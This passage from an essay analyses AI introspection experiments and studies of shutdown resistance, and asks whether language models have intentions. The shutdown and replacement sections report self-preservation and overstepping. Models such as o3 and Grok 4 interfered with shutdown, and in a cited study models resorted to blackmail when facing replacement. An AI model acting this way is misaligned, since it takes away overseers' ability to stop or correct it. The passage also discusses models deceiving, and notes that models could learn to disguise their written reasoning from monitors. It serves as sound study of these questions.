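Lindsey also ran a test that I Spy lacked, in which the models got the same question and the same patterns but chose their own word. Their answers were related to the inserted word much more often than the one in ten expected by chance. So the patterns affected the models' free answers as well as whether they later claimed to have meant a planted word.

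But the layer that worked best for changing Opus 4.1's answer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, didn't work for changing its claim about the planted word. This is a little like Wegner's view that one system produces acts and another estimates who produced them. The model's claim may depend on an earlier state without depending on the one that would have most influenced its answer.

### Does the model look inward?

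Lindsey proposes four criteria for saying that a model is aware of an internal state. The model's description of the state must be accurate and must depend on the state. That dependence must be internal, so that the model isn't just inferring the state from what it has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state. Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that models meet this last criterion.

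A simpler mechanism could explain the planted-word result. The model might check whether the word in its answer matches what it had predicted. Suppose it gives "frame" a 60% chance, "picture" 38% and "bread" 2%, and the program then picks at random in those proportions. The program will pick "bread" about one time in 50, and this check would then lead the model to disown a word that nobody had planted.

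Most of the later criticism concerns another of Lindsey's experiments. In that one, the experimenters told the model that they might insert a "thought" into its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best setting, and reported nothing on 100 trials without an insertion. (The 20% does not apply to the planted word.)

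Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass this test by noticing that something was unusual, without knowing that anyone had interfered with its activity. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often reported an insertion on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the prompt's effect from an insertion. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open-source models could detect an insertion even when they couldn't reliably identify it. The models tended to guess common, concrete words.

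*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, goes further and argues that current open-source models don't meet Lindsey's criteria of internal dependence and self-representation. It compares them to someone who learns that he is angry only by seeing his face in a mirror. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is more favourable. It reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts, and traces detection to activity spread across many parts of the model.

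The planted-word experiment partly escapes these objections. If the model noticed only that something was odd, the pattern for "volcanoes" should have affected its claim about "bread" as much as the pattern for "bread" did. A general tendency to say yes would have the same problem. But Singh and colleagues' main point still applies, because checking a word against a prediction doesn't require the model to represent the prediction as its own. One could test this by mentioning a bakery earlier in the conversation. If the model then accepted a planted "bread" just as readily, its claim would depend on whether it expected the word, wherever the expectation came from. (A person who had just walked past a bakery might make the same mistake.)

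How a question is asked also affects what a model reports about itself. *Latent Introspection* describes a Qwen model that denied in writing that anyone had inserted a concept, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detection. Giving the model accurate information about how models might introspect raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about its own state.

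Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that a model recognises its own writing without being asked, by measuring how uncertain models were about the next token. When Llama-3.1-70B read answers to 20 prompts, it was more certain of the next token in its own answers than in those written by other models. All five models they compared showed this pattern. The base version of Llama, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, did not.

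They also found that models can report that someone else wrote part of their answer, but through a different mechanism, which operates only just before the report. If so, a model works out who wrote the text when someone asks, rather than keeping a running sense of authorship as it writes. Wegner made a similar claim about people.

### Carrying on after a shutdown notice

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. While solving maths problems, the models were told that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 often interfered, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

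One explanation is that these models had a goal of surviving. Another is that they had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't determine which took priority. A person whose boss says "finish this report" and "leave when the building closes" might stay late only to finish the report.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate these explanations in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They ran their own version of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times in each condition, and counted how often the model immediately asked for the next problem, which let the shutdown happen.

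| What the model learned | Complied immediately |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| Beforehand, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Beforehand, that allowing it took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| Nothing beforehand, and the shutdown came only after it had finished | 100% |

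The team counted a run as a failure unless Gemini immediately requested the next problem, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini fought the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Even an attempt to hand in the answers early counted as a failure. Sometimes Gemini did nothing because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions corrected that misunderstanding and made the priority clear, so the rise from 84% to 100% may reflect both changes.

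The team also tested the clearer instructions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Neither tried to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs each. With no attempts in 1,000 runs, we can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, though only for this test and this wording. The researchers don't claim that their instructions would work elsewhere.

The last row of the table is the best evidence against a strong goal of surviving. That condition removes the conflict with the task without telling the model to put shutdown first, so a model that wanted to keep running would still have had a reason to resist. The team accepts that the model could have had a weaker wish to survive, which the instruction to shut down outweighed. An experimenter could also threaten the task but not the model. If Gemini resisted just as much when someone was about to switch off a different computer that held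 the maths problems, its resistance would have little to do with survival.

### Where clearer instructions did not work

Palisade's later experiments make it harder to attribute every model's resistance to confusion. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade told models in one prompt that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction." Stricter wording usually reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. But xAI's Grok 4 resisted 97% of the time with stricter wording, up from 93%. Palisade named survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible reasons, but said they couldn't be the whole explanation.

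The DeepMind team tested Palisade's clearer prompts and found that they worked less well than its own, which it took as further evidence that models are sensitive to wording. That conclusion is reasonable for Gemini but explains little about Grok 4. If confusion about priority caused its resistance, a plain statement of the priority should have reduced it, unless the model didn't take the statement at face value.

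Gemini sometimes didn't. Its written reasoning often raised the possibility that the situation was a puzzle and the real challenge was to finish the problems despite the notice. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the original warning wasn't very ambiguous, since people who have agreed to give up their pen during a quiz don't hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice there announces that taking the key will end the game, most players will assume the announcement is part of the game.

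Other commenters questioned whether the two explanations conflict. A model whose goal is to finish its problems has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish them once it is off. The same would be true of almost any goal, so a model could resist shutdown in many situations without having survival as a goal in itself. The researcher accepted this but thought the difference still mattered. If the model resists only because of the task, the people who set the task can tell it to put shutdown first, but that may not work if its goal is to survive whatever the task is.

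A commenter also cited an Anthropic study in which most of the models tested resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have the same priorities. The researchers suspected that the causes were a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the scenario. So the DeepMind result doesn't establish what models do when no task competes with the shutdown.

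### Two unknowns at once

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why such disputes are hard to resolve. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We have a good idea of what animals want, because most of them want to eat, escape, fight or mate. If a hungry dog ignores a covered dish, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. But we may know neither what a language model wants nor what it believes.

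The shutdown tests show how much this matters:

| Possible goal | Possible belief about the shutdown | Likely behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finish the problems | It is real | Resists |
| Solve the puzzle | It is part of the puzzle | Resists |
| Keep running | It is real | Resists |
| Keep running | It is only pretend | Complies |

Whether a model resists or complies therefore doesn't show whether it wants to survive. The DeepMind team had expected the threat of being wiped and replaced to bring out any survival drive, but it also says that models may well recognise the test as contrived, in which case they would have nothing to resist.

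Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, that behaviour alone can't determine both what someone wants and how they pursue it, applies to people too. We can still infer what people want partly because we assume they are like us. Smith and colleagues think this assumption is much less safe for language models, whose apparent beliefs can change with a few words in the prompt. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They suspect that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it wasn't lying when it gave the wrong name.

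Role-play also makes intention hard to infer. In one test, a model plays a secret service agent who guards a secure facility and must tell the president whether the documents there are safe. Gemini falsely claimed that they were, but it also described its character's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. It may have intended to write a scene rather than to mislead anyone.

An agent may mislead someone without intending to. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second, simpler explanation seems more likely. Researchers can vary a language model's situation in the same way and much more easily, but they still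 need to know whether the change has altered the model's beliefs or only given it a new role to play.

In an ordinary conversation, a model only writes, so if it contradicts itself, we have no separate action to show which statement it believes. If a person says a safe is empty and then goes to fetch money from it, the action shows that they don't believe what they said. The shutdown tests are better in this respect because the models could act on a computer as well as write.

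### Reasons in writing

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives an observer something like the thoughts of Davidson's Larry on the way to the barber. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. This supports the view that it resisted for the sake of the task. The written reasoning also led the DeepMind team to state the priority more clearly, and Gemini's behaviour then changed, which supported what it had written.

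The team used Gemini itself, with some human checks, to classify the reasoning in the runs where Gemini hadn't complied. It wondered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of these runs when it had no advance warning, and in 89% when it did. We can turn these figures into approximate numbers of runs:

| | No advance warning | Advance warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs without immediate compliance | 930 | 160 |
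| Wondered whether the notice was part of the challenge | 307 | 142 |
| Did not wonder this in writing | 623 | 18 |

The warning got rid of almost all the failures in which Gemini took the situation at face value, but only about half of those in which it suspected a puzzle. This fits the idea that an instruction has less effect on a model that thinks the instruction is part of a game. But the percentages cover only the runs in which Gemini failed to comply. If it suspected a puzzle just as often when it complied, the suspicion wouldn't explain the difference. Looking for readiness potentials only before movements has the same problem, because it can't show how often they occur without a movement.

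A written reason can also be made up. When Lindsey's models accepted "bread" as their own, they sometimes explained why they had chosen it, although they hadn't. Reasoning that comes before an act is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because it could have influenced the act. But it could also be a side effect of whatever produced the act, like the willing in the earlier-state model.

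Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and looked at the effect on its answer. If the answer changes, the written reasoning was helping to produce it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it some other way, or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers altered models' reasoning and then asked the models whether anyone had tampered with it. The models noticed only some of the time, so a model may act on a reason that somebody else wrote and treat it as its own.

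Smith and colleagues regard written reasoning as good evidence about current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing down a plan. If so, a model that made a long, intricate attempt to avoid shutdown without ever mentioning survival would give us some evidence against a survival motive. The omission would tell us much less if the model took only a single quick action, which it might manage without writing anything. Smith and colleagues also expect the evidence to weaken if future models can plan more without writing, or learn to disguise what they write.

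### Whether these are intentions

For practical purposes, Smith and colleagues take Dennett's intentional stance towards models. Programmers routinely do the same. One might say that Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using a different software tool, and then fix the problem by correcting it. By Dennett's standard, Gemini did intend to finish the maths problems. This intention explains why it complied once the problems were done. If it had strongly wished to survive, we would have expected it to resist.

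Some philosophers also require an inner representation of each belief. Smith and colleagues think such a representation might be enough for belief but isn't necessary. If they are right, a model's goal, like the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early, may not correspond to any single internal state, and it could be hard to find the model's intentions by looking inside it.

A more radical doubt is whether anyone is there to have the intention. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe a view, which they trace to the writer Janus and to Murray Shanahan, that a language model is a simulator with no identity of its own. It learned to continue all kinds of text, so it can produce the words of a pirate or a scientist as well as a helpful assistant. On this view, "Gemini intended to finish the problems" is like "Hamlet intended to kill the king". Both are true of a character, but we shouldn't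 attribute the intention to whatever produces the character's lines.

Asvin G. and Lindsey think that later training may change this, because it rewards the model for what the assistant does and not only for predicting text. They found that models with this training largely settle on a topic for an open-ended answer before they write the first word. When they started the answer on another topic, the model became less certain about what came next. The model's state before it starts writing has one feature of an intention, since it settles the topic. To show that this state also guides the writing, they would have to change it and see whether the topic changed too.

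I think the comparison with Hamlet is weaker for a model that can act on a computer. Hamlet's intentions have no effect outside the play, but a model that continues a character's plan can stop a real shutdown. Anyone who wants to predict what happens next has to take the intention into account, even if we say that it belongs to the character, just as we could say that the computer on Mars and the body it controls share their desires.

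Human intentions also usually last. The man who plans to leave the party at eleven still has that plan at half past ten, and would probably keep it if he moved to another room. Gemini's goal of finishing the problems came from its instructions and may have lasted no longer than the conversation. One of the DeepMind researchers said he would worry more about a goal that a model carried from one conversation to the next. A commenter replied that a model could work out in each new conversation that a shutdown would get in its way. We would have to give a particular model many unrelated tasks, and sometimes no task, and see whether it still resisted shutdown to decide which of them is right about it.
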